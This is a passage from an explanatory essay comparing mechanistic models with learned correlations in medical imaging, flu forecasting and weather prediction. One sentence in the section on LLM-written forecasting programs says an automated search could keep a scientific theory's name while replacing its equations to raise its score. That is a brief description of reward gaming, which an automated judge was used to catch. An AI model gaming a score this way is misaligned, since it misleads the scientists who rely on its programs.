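Even a bottleneck without leakage describes how the model reaches its answer, not how the disease works. Koh and colleagues say that correcting a concept intervenes on the model, not on the patient. In their example, swelling accompanies arthritis, so telling the model that a knee is swollen may improve its diagnosis, but making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis.

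Diagnosis from images generally infers a cause from its effects. Pneumonia produces the shadow on the lung, so a predictor restricted to the direct causes of pneumonia would have to ignore the X-ray. A diagnostic model needs effects of the disease that look the same at every hospital, and choosing them requires knowing how both the disease and the hospital affect the image.

A readable list of concepts can still include traces of treatment rather than disease. One of the 13 chest findings is "support device", which could include a chest tube. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. In a bottleneck model, anyone could see the large weight on "support device". But the correlation exists wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so tests at other hospitals might well confirm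 it. The model would then fail on emergency department patients whose collapsed lungs nobody has treated yet. As with asthma and pneumonia, a reader who doesn't know what the doctors did can't tell that the weight is dangerous.

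## Influenza: search-query correlations against epidemic models

The developers of the X-ray classifiers had no explicit model of how pneumonia appears in pixels. Epidemiologists have had one for the spread of an infection since 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published equations for the course of an epidemic. Forecasters can therefore predict the same numbers from these equations or from learned correlations. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run flu forecasting contests open to both approaches almost every year since 2013.

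### Choosing 45 queries out of 50 million

Each week the CDC publishes the share of visits to the doctor that are for flu-like illness. The figures typically arrive two weeks late. In 2008, the year in which Anderson announced the end of theory, Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the current share from what people were typing into its search engine. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in 2009, and *Social media*, a review of new tools for tracking outbreaks, summarises it. It worked as follows:

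1. Google counted how often people in each part of the country made each of 50 million common queries.
2. A program tested every query separately to see how closely its frequency matched the CDC's figures.
3. The program added together the 45 best-matching queries and fitted one formula to the total.

The formula was

log(I / (1 − I)) = β₀ + β₁ · log(Q / (1 − Q)) + e

Here I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the chosen queries, and e is the error. The equation is simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. The program chose the queries by correlation alone, and the method's flexibility came from this choice. Google reported an accuracy of 97%, meaning a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

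*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that Google Flu Trends matched 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points. With so many terms, some will fit by accident. For example, "high school basketball" correlated strongly with flu because Americans play basketball in winter, when flu is also common, and the developers had to leave such terms out.

Searching through 50 million queries could turn up a strong correlation with flu by chance. If every query were random noise and the 1,152 points were independent, the best query would have a correlation with flu of only about 0.16, too weak to be mistaken for a real predictor. But the points were not independent, because they came from successive weeks and from regions where flu rises and falls at similar times. If they contained only as much information as 20 independent points, the best noise query would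 reach about 0.91.

Removing queries about basketball excludes only the correlations that look absurd. Queries about coughs may follow winter colds rather than flu, even though they seem relevant, and nobody could tell which they follow from a few ordinary winters of data.

### Why Flu Trends failed

Flu Trends completely missed the H1N1 pandemic that began in spring 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) explain in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that Google rebuilt the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic. From August 2011, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

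Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a simple projection based on the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year. They also tested a combination of the two, which corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from late CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu than Flu Trends. The searches still contained useful information, since adding them to a projection from those figures reduced its error by a quarter. Like the blood marker after the hospital changed its analyser, they were a proxy with an outdated weight. Google could have corrected the weight because it received new flu figures from the CDC every week.

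Lazer and colleagues give two causes for the failures, each explaining a different part of the record. One is overfitting to a small number of winters, which explains why the model missed the pandemic, because a model that partly detects winter will fail to detect flu that arrives in spring.

The overestimates more likely came from changes to the search engine. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who looks up flu and then clicks on a suggested search for treatments adds to Q without being any more ill. When both shares are small and β₁ is 1, a 50% rise in flu searches raises the estimate by about 50%, whatever the reason for the searches. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold,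 closely tracked Flu Trends' errors.

Testing the model on more past seasons could have exposed the overfitting, but not the effect of a feature that Google's engineers had not yet added. The evidence for this second cause is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 queries and outsiders could not rerun the model. Although the model's formula fits on one line, withholding the queries made it as hard to check as COMPAS.

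Google blamed the overestimates on healthy people searching after heavy news coverage of flu, and announced changes in October 2013. Lazer and colleagues accept that the news may have contributed in the 2012–13 season but doubt that it could explain two years of overestimates. "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", their follow-up, covers the 2013–14 season. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

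Researchers still use search data, but usually alongside official figures. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two to predict when outbreaks will begin.

### Susceptible, infected and recovered

The simplest mechanistic model divides a population of N people into three compartments. S people can still catch the disease, I people are infected, and R people have recovered and are immune. The equations give the daily flow between them:

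dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Since only a fraction S/N are, the number falls as the epidemic proceeds. γ is the rate of recovery, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

In a city of a million people with β = 0.375 and γ = 0.25, infections last four days and each infected person at first infects 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5 others. When 1,000 people are infected and nearly everyone else is susceptible, there are about 375 new infections and 250 recoveries a day, so the number of infected people rises by about 125. Growth stops when the susceptible share of the population falls to two-thirds, because each infected person then infects just one other. The model therefore predicts a peak even if nobody has yet observed one. By the end of the outbreak, 58% of the city has caught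 the disease.

We can use the same equations to estimate the effect of a vaccination campaign. If the vaccine protects completely and the campaign finishes before the outbreak starts, we can move the vaccinated people from S to R and run the model again.

| Vaccinated | Infected during the outbreak | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 42% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.2% |
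| 34% | No outbreak | – |

Vaccinating 20% of the city prevents infections in 33% of it, because people who are immune also stop passing on the virus. Flu Trends could not have made this prediction about an intervention, because its formula has no term for vaccination. Publicity for a vaccination campaign might even increase flu searches and raise the estimate while infections fell.

An epidemic model's answer is only as good as its equations and the numbers put into them. Flu vaccines protect imperfectly, people don't mix evenly, and many are already partly immune from earlier seasons. Modellers can add compartments for some of these complications and let the transmission rate depend on the climate, as *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting* notes. Each addition brings more numbers to estimate.

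Early in an outbreak, the data may not even determine β and γ. Hospitals see only an unknown fraction of infections, so their early counts show the growth rate but little else. If β were 0.625 and γ were 0.5, the 1,000 infected people would infect 625 others a day while 500 recovered, so the total would again rise by 125. But each person would infect 1.25 others at first, and the outbreak would reach 37% of the city instead of 58%. To choose between the two versions, forecasters need other evidence, such as how long people remain infectious. They also need to know how many people are susceptible at the start, which nobody measures as directly as weather stations measure the air.

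### Results of the forecasting contests

*Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, a 2018 comparison, describes statistical forecasts as treating an outbreak as a series of numbers and extending it without representing transmission. The paper also states that the pooled judgement of human forecasters can match or beat most models, mechanistic or statistical, for some targets.

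In 2019, Nicholas Reich and colleagues published the broadest early comparison of statistical and mechanistic models, covering 22 models over seven American flu seasons, from 2010–11 to 2016–17. More than half of the models consistently beat a historical average when forecasting one to three weeks ahead. The best statistical models were about as accurate as the best mechanistic ones, and slightly more accurate one week ahead. Recent counts already contain most of the information useful for such short-term forecasts, so knowing how the virus spreads adds little.

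Combining models helped more than choosing one kind. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* reports that in the 2017–18 season, a weighted average of 21 models did better on average than each of its components and came second in the CDC's contest.

The contest, called FluSight, now asks for forecasts of weekly hospital admissions up to several weeks ahead. Teams submit ranges as well as single numbers, and the organisers judge them by the weighted interval score, or WIS. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

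(α/2) × width of the range + distance by which the outcome falls outside it

The WIS averages these penalties over many ranges and includes the error of the central forecast, so lower is better. Suppose a team gives a 95% range of 300 to 500 admissions and 520 people are admitted. The penalty is 0.025 × 200 + 20 = 25. A wider range of 100 to 900 would contain the outcome but still incur a penalty of 20.

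The organisers compare every model with a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count. They also combine the submissions into an ensemble, which the CDC uses in its public forecasts. The table draws on *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis and colleagues, 2024) and CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). The table's last row counts only models that consistently beat the baseline in every state and nationally.

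| Season | Models scored | Models better than the baseline | Rank of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 18 | 12 | 5th |
| 2025–26 | 39 | 12 | 7th |

In 2021–22, most of the expert teams would have done at least as well by repeating last week's number. That season followed a winter with hardly any flu, which may have made past patterns a poor guide for both kinds of model.

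Forecasts are least reliable when the trend changes, which is when hospitals most need them. In the 2025–26 season, the ensemble's ranges missed both the sharp rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. A compartment model can in principle predict such a turning point because it represents the falling number of susceptible people, but getting the date right requires starting numbers that early data leave uncertain. Some forecasters therefore switch methods. Predictive Science, for example, fits a model to each state's admissions but uses a statistical model instead when it considers the future trend very uncertain.

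No single approach has dominated the corresponding contest for COVID-19. The strongest individual entries have included a statistical model that extends recent trends, a set of boosted trees, and an epidemiological model that estimates how many people each case infects.

These contests score models only on forecasts of what actually happens. Like the pneumonia scores, a model's rank therefore does not show how well it would predict the effect of an intervention such as a vaccination campaign.

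### Forecasting programs written by AI

In September 2025 Google researchers reported a system that writes its own forecasting programs. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how it works:

1. A large language model receives the task, the data and sometimes a summary of an existing method, and writes a program.
2. A computer runs the program and scores its forecasts for the previous six weeks.
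3. A search algorithm selects an earlier program to improve, favouring high scores but also giving less-explored programs a chance.
4. The language model rewrites the selected program, and the cycle repeats, typically until the score stops improving after several hundred attempts.

For COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, the resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to reproduce other teams' methods, combine them in pairs and try new ideas. Fourteen of the resulting programs beat the official ensemble, and ten of those were combinations. One combination joined an epidemiological model to a statistical model of recent trends, so the theory of transmission constrained its forecasts but they could still respond quickly to new data.

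This suggests that including a mechanistic model in a combination can help, but the evidence is thin. The successful combinations most often included a model of recent trends and a simple historical average, neither of which represents transmission. The experiment also covered only three forecast dates, and the forecasts for 52 states and territories on those dates are far from independent. With dozens of programs competing, some could have beaten the ensemble by luck. Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising a predictive program from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes.

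The season-long result had a more serious flaw. Google's programs used corrected hospital counts, while the official ensemble had to use the counts available at the time. The latest of those counts may later change considerably, because hospitals often report late or correct their figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much the latest count later changed.

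| Later change in the latest count | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The two forecasts were equally accurate where the counts barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 cases, all with especially large corrections, accounted for a fifth of Google's advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that the reported 11% improvement came almost entirely from the corrected data. They are still impressed that the programs matched the ensemble.

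Forecasting in real time avoids this problem because nobody can use corrections that don't exist yet. During the 2025–26 season, Google submitted weekly forecasts that averaged several machine-written models. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that this average matched or beat the official ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases.

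These reports come from Google and its collaborators, and Google Research (2026) acknowledges that Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project. But Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier result, accept that the new system topped the rankings for all three diseases. They see no contradiction with their own findings, because Google had changed its method substantially and models' relative performance can vary a lot from season to season. Google also said in September that it had come first in the CDC's own flu evaluation (Shamsi, 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*).

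We cannot tell from the high rank of an average of varied models how much the mechanistic ones contributed, but the rank is evidence that accurate forecasts need not come from a single opaque network. A language model wrote the programs, but each is ordinary code that an epidemiologist can read and change. Martinson and colleagues also used an automated judge to check that programs meant to follow a scientific theory did follow it. Without this check, the search could keep a theory's name while replacing its equations with whatever improved the score.

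Mechanistic models can also supply training data. Detailed records of flu admissions began only during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a neural network has few real seasons to learn from. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, added simulated flu seasons to the training data for a type of network used to generate images. As with the networks trained on simulated tables, the mechanistic model shapes the training data but isn't part of the trained network.

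## Weather forecasting: learned models against the equations of physics

Since 2022, neural networks trained on records of past weather have matched or beaten the best physical forecasts on most routine measures. They have done so in a field where explicit models should have the best chance of being more accurate than learned correlations. Unlike flu forecasters, weather forecasters have well-tested equations for how air moves and daily measurements of the atmosphere from stations, balloons and satellites. Weather services have used computers to solve these equations since the 1950s.

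### How a physical model computes a forecast

A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. From the laws of motion and the conservation of mass, energy and water, it calculates how fast each value is changing. It then moves the whole atmosphere forward by a few minutes and repeats the calculation. For the eastward wind u, leaving out some small terms, the equation is

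du/dt = f·v − (1/ρ)·∂p/∂x + F

Here v is the northward wind, p the pressure, ρ the air density and F the friction. The number f gives the effect of the Earth's rotation, and is about 0.0001 per second in the northern mid-latitudes.

Suppose the density is 1.25 kg per cubic metre and the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal for every 100 km eastwards. Still air then accelerates eastwards at 0.0008 metres per second squared and reaches about half a metre per second after ten minutes. As it speeds up, the Earth's rotation turns it to the right. Without friction, the two forces cancel once the air moves at 8 metres per second along the lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance, and most large-scale winds outside the tropics are close to it.

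The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the best-known physical model. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, has cells roughly 10 km wide, so a single cloud or patch of turbulence can fit inside one. The model estimates the average effect of such small features with simplified formulas. Scientists have fitted the constants in these formulas to measurements or tuned them to improve the forecasts. The model is therefore mechanistic for large-scale winds and partly correlational for clouds and turbulence.

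A forecast also needs a starting state for every cell, including those with no instruments. To get one, the centre corrects its previous short forecast with new observations, a process called data assimilation. If the forecast for a town is 20°C with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer with an error variance of 2 reads 21.5°C, the best estimate is 20 + (1/3) × 1.5 = 20.5°C. Over an ocean with few observations, the estimate depends much more on the physical model.

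### How a learned model computes a forecast

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network N:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

The state x contains the same kinds of variables, and the step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. Developers train the network to match the weather that followed. To forecast ten days ahead, the program feeds each output back in as the next input.

The training data usually come from ERA5, the European Centre's hour-by-hour reconstruction of past weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physical model with cells about 31 km wide produced ERA5 by assimilating old observations. A mechanistic model therefore shapes what the network learns, as with the simulated flu seasons. Learned models forecast without the equations, but most still need a physical model to supply their starting state. The first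 ones that forecast directly from observations are now appearing.

Learned weather models also have an advantage over the hospital and credit scores, because their inputs describe most of what directly produces the weather a few hours later, and later weather cannot affect earlier weather. In the blood marker example, an ordinary fit gave the proxy no weight once the hospital could measure every cause. A network that predicts the atmosphere's next state is fairly close to that situation. But ERA5 leaves out small-scale motion and some variables, so the network may still rely on proxies for them.

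### The gain in accuracy and computing cost

Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast in 2023. They trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and compared it with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of them. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while HRES needs a supercomputer.

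GraphCast gives one forecast with no measure of its uncertainty. Forecasting centres that use physical models deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of many forecasts from slightly different starting states. Ilan Price and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built GenCast to generate such an ensemble with a method from image generation. GenCast beat the European Centre's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations, and each 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on one chip.

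The European Centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures and said that making a forecast used about a thousandth of the energy. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with a system adapted from GraphCast. The service says a 16-day forecast needs 0.3% of the computing power used by the system's physics-based counterpart. *AICON* (2026) describes another operational global model, from the German weather service.

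These savings don't account for running the physical models that help produce the training data and starting states. A weather service that stopped running its physical model would need another source for both. The main centres run the two kinds of model side by side.

### Do learned models behave physically?

A network could produce accurate forecasts by matching patterns in the data without representing how disturbances spread through air. To test this, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei, situations unlike any in its training data. They started from an average atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. At every step, they subtracted the change that the network would have made to this average state, so that it stayed constant:

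new state = N(state) − [N(average) − average] + added heating

Any remaining change therefore came from the disturbance that they had introduced. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented this. Instead, disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds in all four experiments:

- **Heating in the tropics.** Weak, steady heating produced the wind pattern that theory predicts nearby, and waves that later reached the middle latitudes.
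- **A winter disturbance over the Pacific.** It developed into realistic storms and weather fronts, with much weaker storms under summer conditions.
- **An area of low pressure without wind.** Air flowed inwards at about 5 metres per second after one hour, then turned to the right. After six hours it was blowing almost along the lines of equal pressure, close to geostrophic balance.
- **A seed for an Atlantic hurricane.** Disturbances deeper than about 5 hectopascals intensified quickly and weaker ones did not. When the researchers removed all water vapour from the air, a strong disturbance died away, as it should without the heat that condensing vapour releases.

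The last experiment is an intervention on the model, and the network's output was right even though dry air over a tropical ocean never occurs in the data. However, Hakim and Masanam checked the results against theory and earlier research without running the same experiments on a physical model, and they claim only qualitative agreement.

Learned models do much worse when tested on whether they can simulate the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes how this effect works in a physical model. A tiny error in the starting state grows very quickly where there are thunderstorms, then spreads to larger scales, and after about two weeks it affects even the largest weather patterns. Making the initial error smaller brings less and less benefit, so there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

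*Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that errors in learned models grow at a similar slow rate whatever their initial size. This wrongly implies that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When Selz and Craig tested more models in 2026, some showed fast early growth, but only because of numerical noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined error growth and the transfer of energy between large and small scales in four recent ensemble models. Errors spread to larger scales correctly, but the smallest errors still grew too slowly at first.

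The flaw matters little for everyday forecasts, because errors as large as today's measurement errors grow in a mostly realistic way in the networks. It may even be part of why the forecasts are good. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a physical model has to compute small, fast motions, and errors in these soon spread to the larger patterns. A network trained on coarse data learns how small motions affect large ones on average, without computing the small ones. As with Shmueli's smaller statistical models, leaving out part of the true process can improve prediction.

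A test of the idea used a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at short intervals behaved much more like the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with 1-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, although its errors grew more realistically.

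The 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps, so part of its loss may come from small errors that accumulate with each step. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. The artificial atmosphere therefore provides better evidence for the explanation than Pangu-Weather does.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. One reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the equivalent forecast. The physical equations cannot do this, because friction and mixing destroy information, and small errors grow rapidly when a program tries to reverse these processes. The backward network must be using statistical regularities in the coarse data, and the forecasting network may well use some similar ones.

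### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Causal equations should help most when the weather is unlike anything in the records. To find out whether a network can go beyond its experience, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that is cheap to train, and prepared five training sets:

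1. all the data from 1979 to 2015;
2. the same data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
3. a set of the same size as the second, with the strong cyclones kept and other moments removed at random;
4. a set without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
5. a set without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

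They trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. These cyclones were about Category 5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

Networks trained on the first or third set followed these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from networks trained without strong tropical cyclones, the storms stopped deepening at around 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started these networks from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken. Yet they forecast global weather about as accurately on average as the other networks, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

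Networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones could still forecast some of them if their training data included strong Pacific ones, and the reverse was also true. Low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, which were in every training set, did not help. They get their energy from temperature contrasts instead of condensing water, and their winds relate differently to pressure.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the winds in the forecast cyclones balanced the pressure. For air circling a storm at speed V and distance r from the centre, the balance is

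g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure and g is gravity. It held in ERA5 but failed within about 200 km of the centre in the forecasts, whether or not the network had seen strong cyclones. Forcing the network to obey this equation might therefore not have cured its failure on unseen storms.

### Record heat, cold and wind

FourCastNet is now old, and its successors score far better. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three later models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They counted each grid cell and time separately, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

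Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had the smallest error at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

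Part of this pattern could arise without any cap. GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, so when the outcome is uncertain, its best forecast is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a place's temperature varies around its average with a variance of 9, and that a physical forecast equals the true departure from average plus an independent error of variance 3. Multiplying that forecast by 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 minimises the mean squared error and moves extreme forecasts a quarter of the way back to the average.

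| Forecast | Typical error over all days | Typical error on a day 8°C above average |
|---|---|---|
| Physical forecast | 1.7°C | 1.7°C |
| The same forecast × 0.75 | 1.5°C | 2.4°C |

The second forecast is better overall but worse on the hot day, when it is 2°C too cool on average. On a day 12°C above average, it would be 3°C too cool. Yet it contains the same information as the first, because dividing its departures from average by 0.75 recovers the original.

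Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to the comparison with HRES because HRES is a single physical run and does not average over possible outcomes. They instead compared ensembles on heat over land in 2022. The learned models were an operational version of GenCast and Google's newer WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN. They added a third competitor, the physical ensemble with a simple statistical correction that weather services often apply.

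One of their measures, the continuous ranked probability score, works much like the score in the flu contests. If X and X′ are two random members of the ensemble and y is the outcome, it is

E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

so it penalises distance from the outcome but allows for honest uncertainty. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. The first two columns of figures give the reduction in each score for forecasts three days ahead. The last two cover lead times from 12 hours to 5 days.

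| Ensemble | Error for all temperatures | Brier score for heat records | Records hotter than every member | Error of the average forecast on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | – | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| Physical, corrected | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| GenCast | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |

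The learned ensembles clearly beat the uncorrected physical ensemble, even on records. Correcting the physical ensemble removed most of its missed records, so much of its weakness came from forecasts that were too cool and too confident. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier scores were still worse than those of the learned models.

These results depend on which reconstruction of the weather counts as the truth. Physical models help produce both the reconstructions used to score forecasts and the data used to train the learned models. Wessel and colleagues used the starting states of HRES, which contain 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at three days, but not at three and a half. When they used measurements from 5,778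 weather stations, the learned models again had better Brier scores for records, by 7% to 19%.

Wessel and colleagues considerably weaken the case against learned models but don't fully refute it. Zhang and colleagues also varied how much they raised each forecast before counting records, which should undo most of the effect of averaging, and HRES still identified records better than GraphCast. Wessel's study covers one year and one variable, leaves out cold and wind, and uses the physical ensemble from before an increase in its resolution. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing the newer kind of model too.

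A local heat record is also an easier test than the experiment by Sun and colleagues, which removed strong tropical cyclones in every region from the training data. Air that is hotter than any on record for London in July may still resemble air over Spain in the training data. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with GenCast or WeatherNext 2, so we do not know whether these models could forecast a kind of extreme missing from all their training data.

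On cyclones of familiar strength, the newer models predict position better than intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three learned ensembles with the physical one on 178 storms in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* For the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, WeatherNext 2 gave the better forecast of position in about 90% of cases. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The learned models did reproduce how wind and pressure vary together once the researchers adjusted for this underestimate.

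Large-scale winds, which are common, determine most of a cyclone's path. Unusual paths can still be hard to predict, at least for older learned models. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

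### Hybrids of equations and learning

The corrected physical ensemble is a simple hybrid. For each place and lead time, the correction replaces the ensemble's average m with

a + b·m + a seasonal adjustment

and rescales its spread. A meteorologist can read every number in it. At three days, WeatherNext 2's error was about 13% lower than that of this hybrid (0.75 / 0.86 = 0.87), which is a rough estimate of the accuracy that a weather service would lose by using physics with a readable correction.

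NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, joins the two more closely. It keeps the equations for large-scale motion and replaces the fitted formulas for clouds, turbulence and other small-scale effects with a neural network:

dx/dt = physics(x) + network(x)

The network works on one vertical column of air at a time. During training, the program runs the network and the equations together to simulate up to several days of weather, compares the result with ERA5, and works back through the equations to find how each weight in the network contributed to the error. The network therefore learns corrections that suit the equations.

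Kochkov and colleagues report that NeuralGCM matched the accuracy of purely learned models, approximately, for forecasts of up to 10 days, and that of the European Centre's ensemble for up to 15 days. Its winds were closer to physical balance than GraphCast's. It could also simulate decades of climate, with realistic numbers and tracks of tropical cyclones, using a small fraction of the usual computation.

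The hybrid model was somewhat slower than GraphCast because its equations require short time steps. Wessel and colleagues could not include it in their main comparison of temperature at 2 metres above the ground, because the published version does not provide that variable. It also did not generalize to a much warmer climate. A model that keeps the equations for large-scale flow can still forecast badly when its learned part, which here includes clouds, is applied to conditions missing from its training data. Sun and colleagues note that such hybrids have no specific way of handling rare events, and that whether they forecast these events better would have to be tested.

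*Breiman's two cultures* (2021) argues that mechanistic models are a third group alongside Breiman's two, and that statisticians can build models anywhere between the three. Weather services have several such options. The American service combines members from its physical and learned ensembles. Zhang and colleagues suggest using physical models to simulate extremes that have never occurred and adding the simulations to the training data.

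Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show one way to find such extremes. They used a weather model that let them calculate how each starting value affects the result, and made small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona in 2022. The altered storm turned towards the American east coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such simulated storms are useful for training only if the model is accurate for storms unlike any observed so far.

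### What people can inspect

A meteorologist can inspect a physical model term by term. Someone who doubts the friction term F can find it in the code, compare it with measurements, change it and run the forecast again. But few people could follow a whole forecast. Terms that can be read this way also aren't all equally reliable, since physicists have tested the laws of motion far more thoroughly than anyone has tested a tuned formula for clouds.

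A learned model has no weight that stands for friction or condensation. Researchers can still experiment on it, as Hakim and Masanam did, and its speed makes this easier than with a physical model. These experiments show how the network responds, but their results apply to the atmosphere only where other evidence supports the network. For example, using Pangu-Weather to calculate how far ahead forecasts could ever reach would give the wrong answer.

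People rely on weather forecasts mainly because they can check them every day, which they can't do with most scores for defendants or borrowers. Daily checks help least with the rarest events, because there are few past cases to count. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, who calls their results a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

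Understanding the physical process helps forecasters anticipate some errors. For instance, the physical ensemble's temperature forecasts are worse at night, and meteorologists can trace much of this to the difficulty of modelling the calm, stable air that forms near the ground after dark. But the networks trained without examples of strong cyclones forecast a moderate storm instead of a devastating one, and nothing in their output indicated the error.

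## Planetary orbits: does accurate prediction mean that a network has found the law?

The experiments on Pangu-Weather tested whether a network responds to disturbances roughly as air does. Planets allow a stricter test, because a single short law governs every orbit. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

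F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

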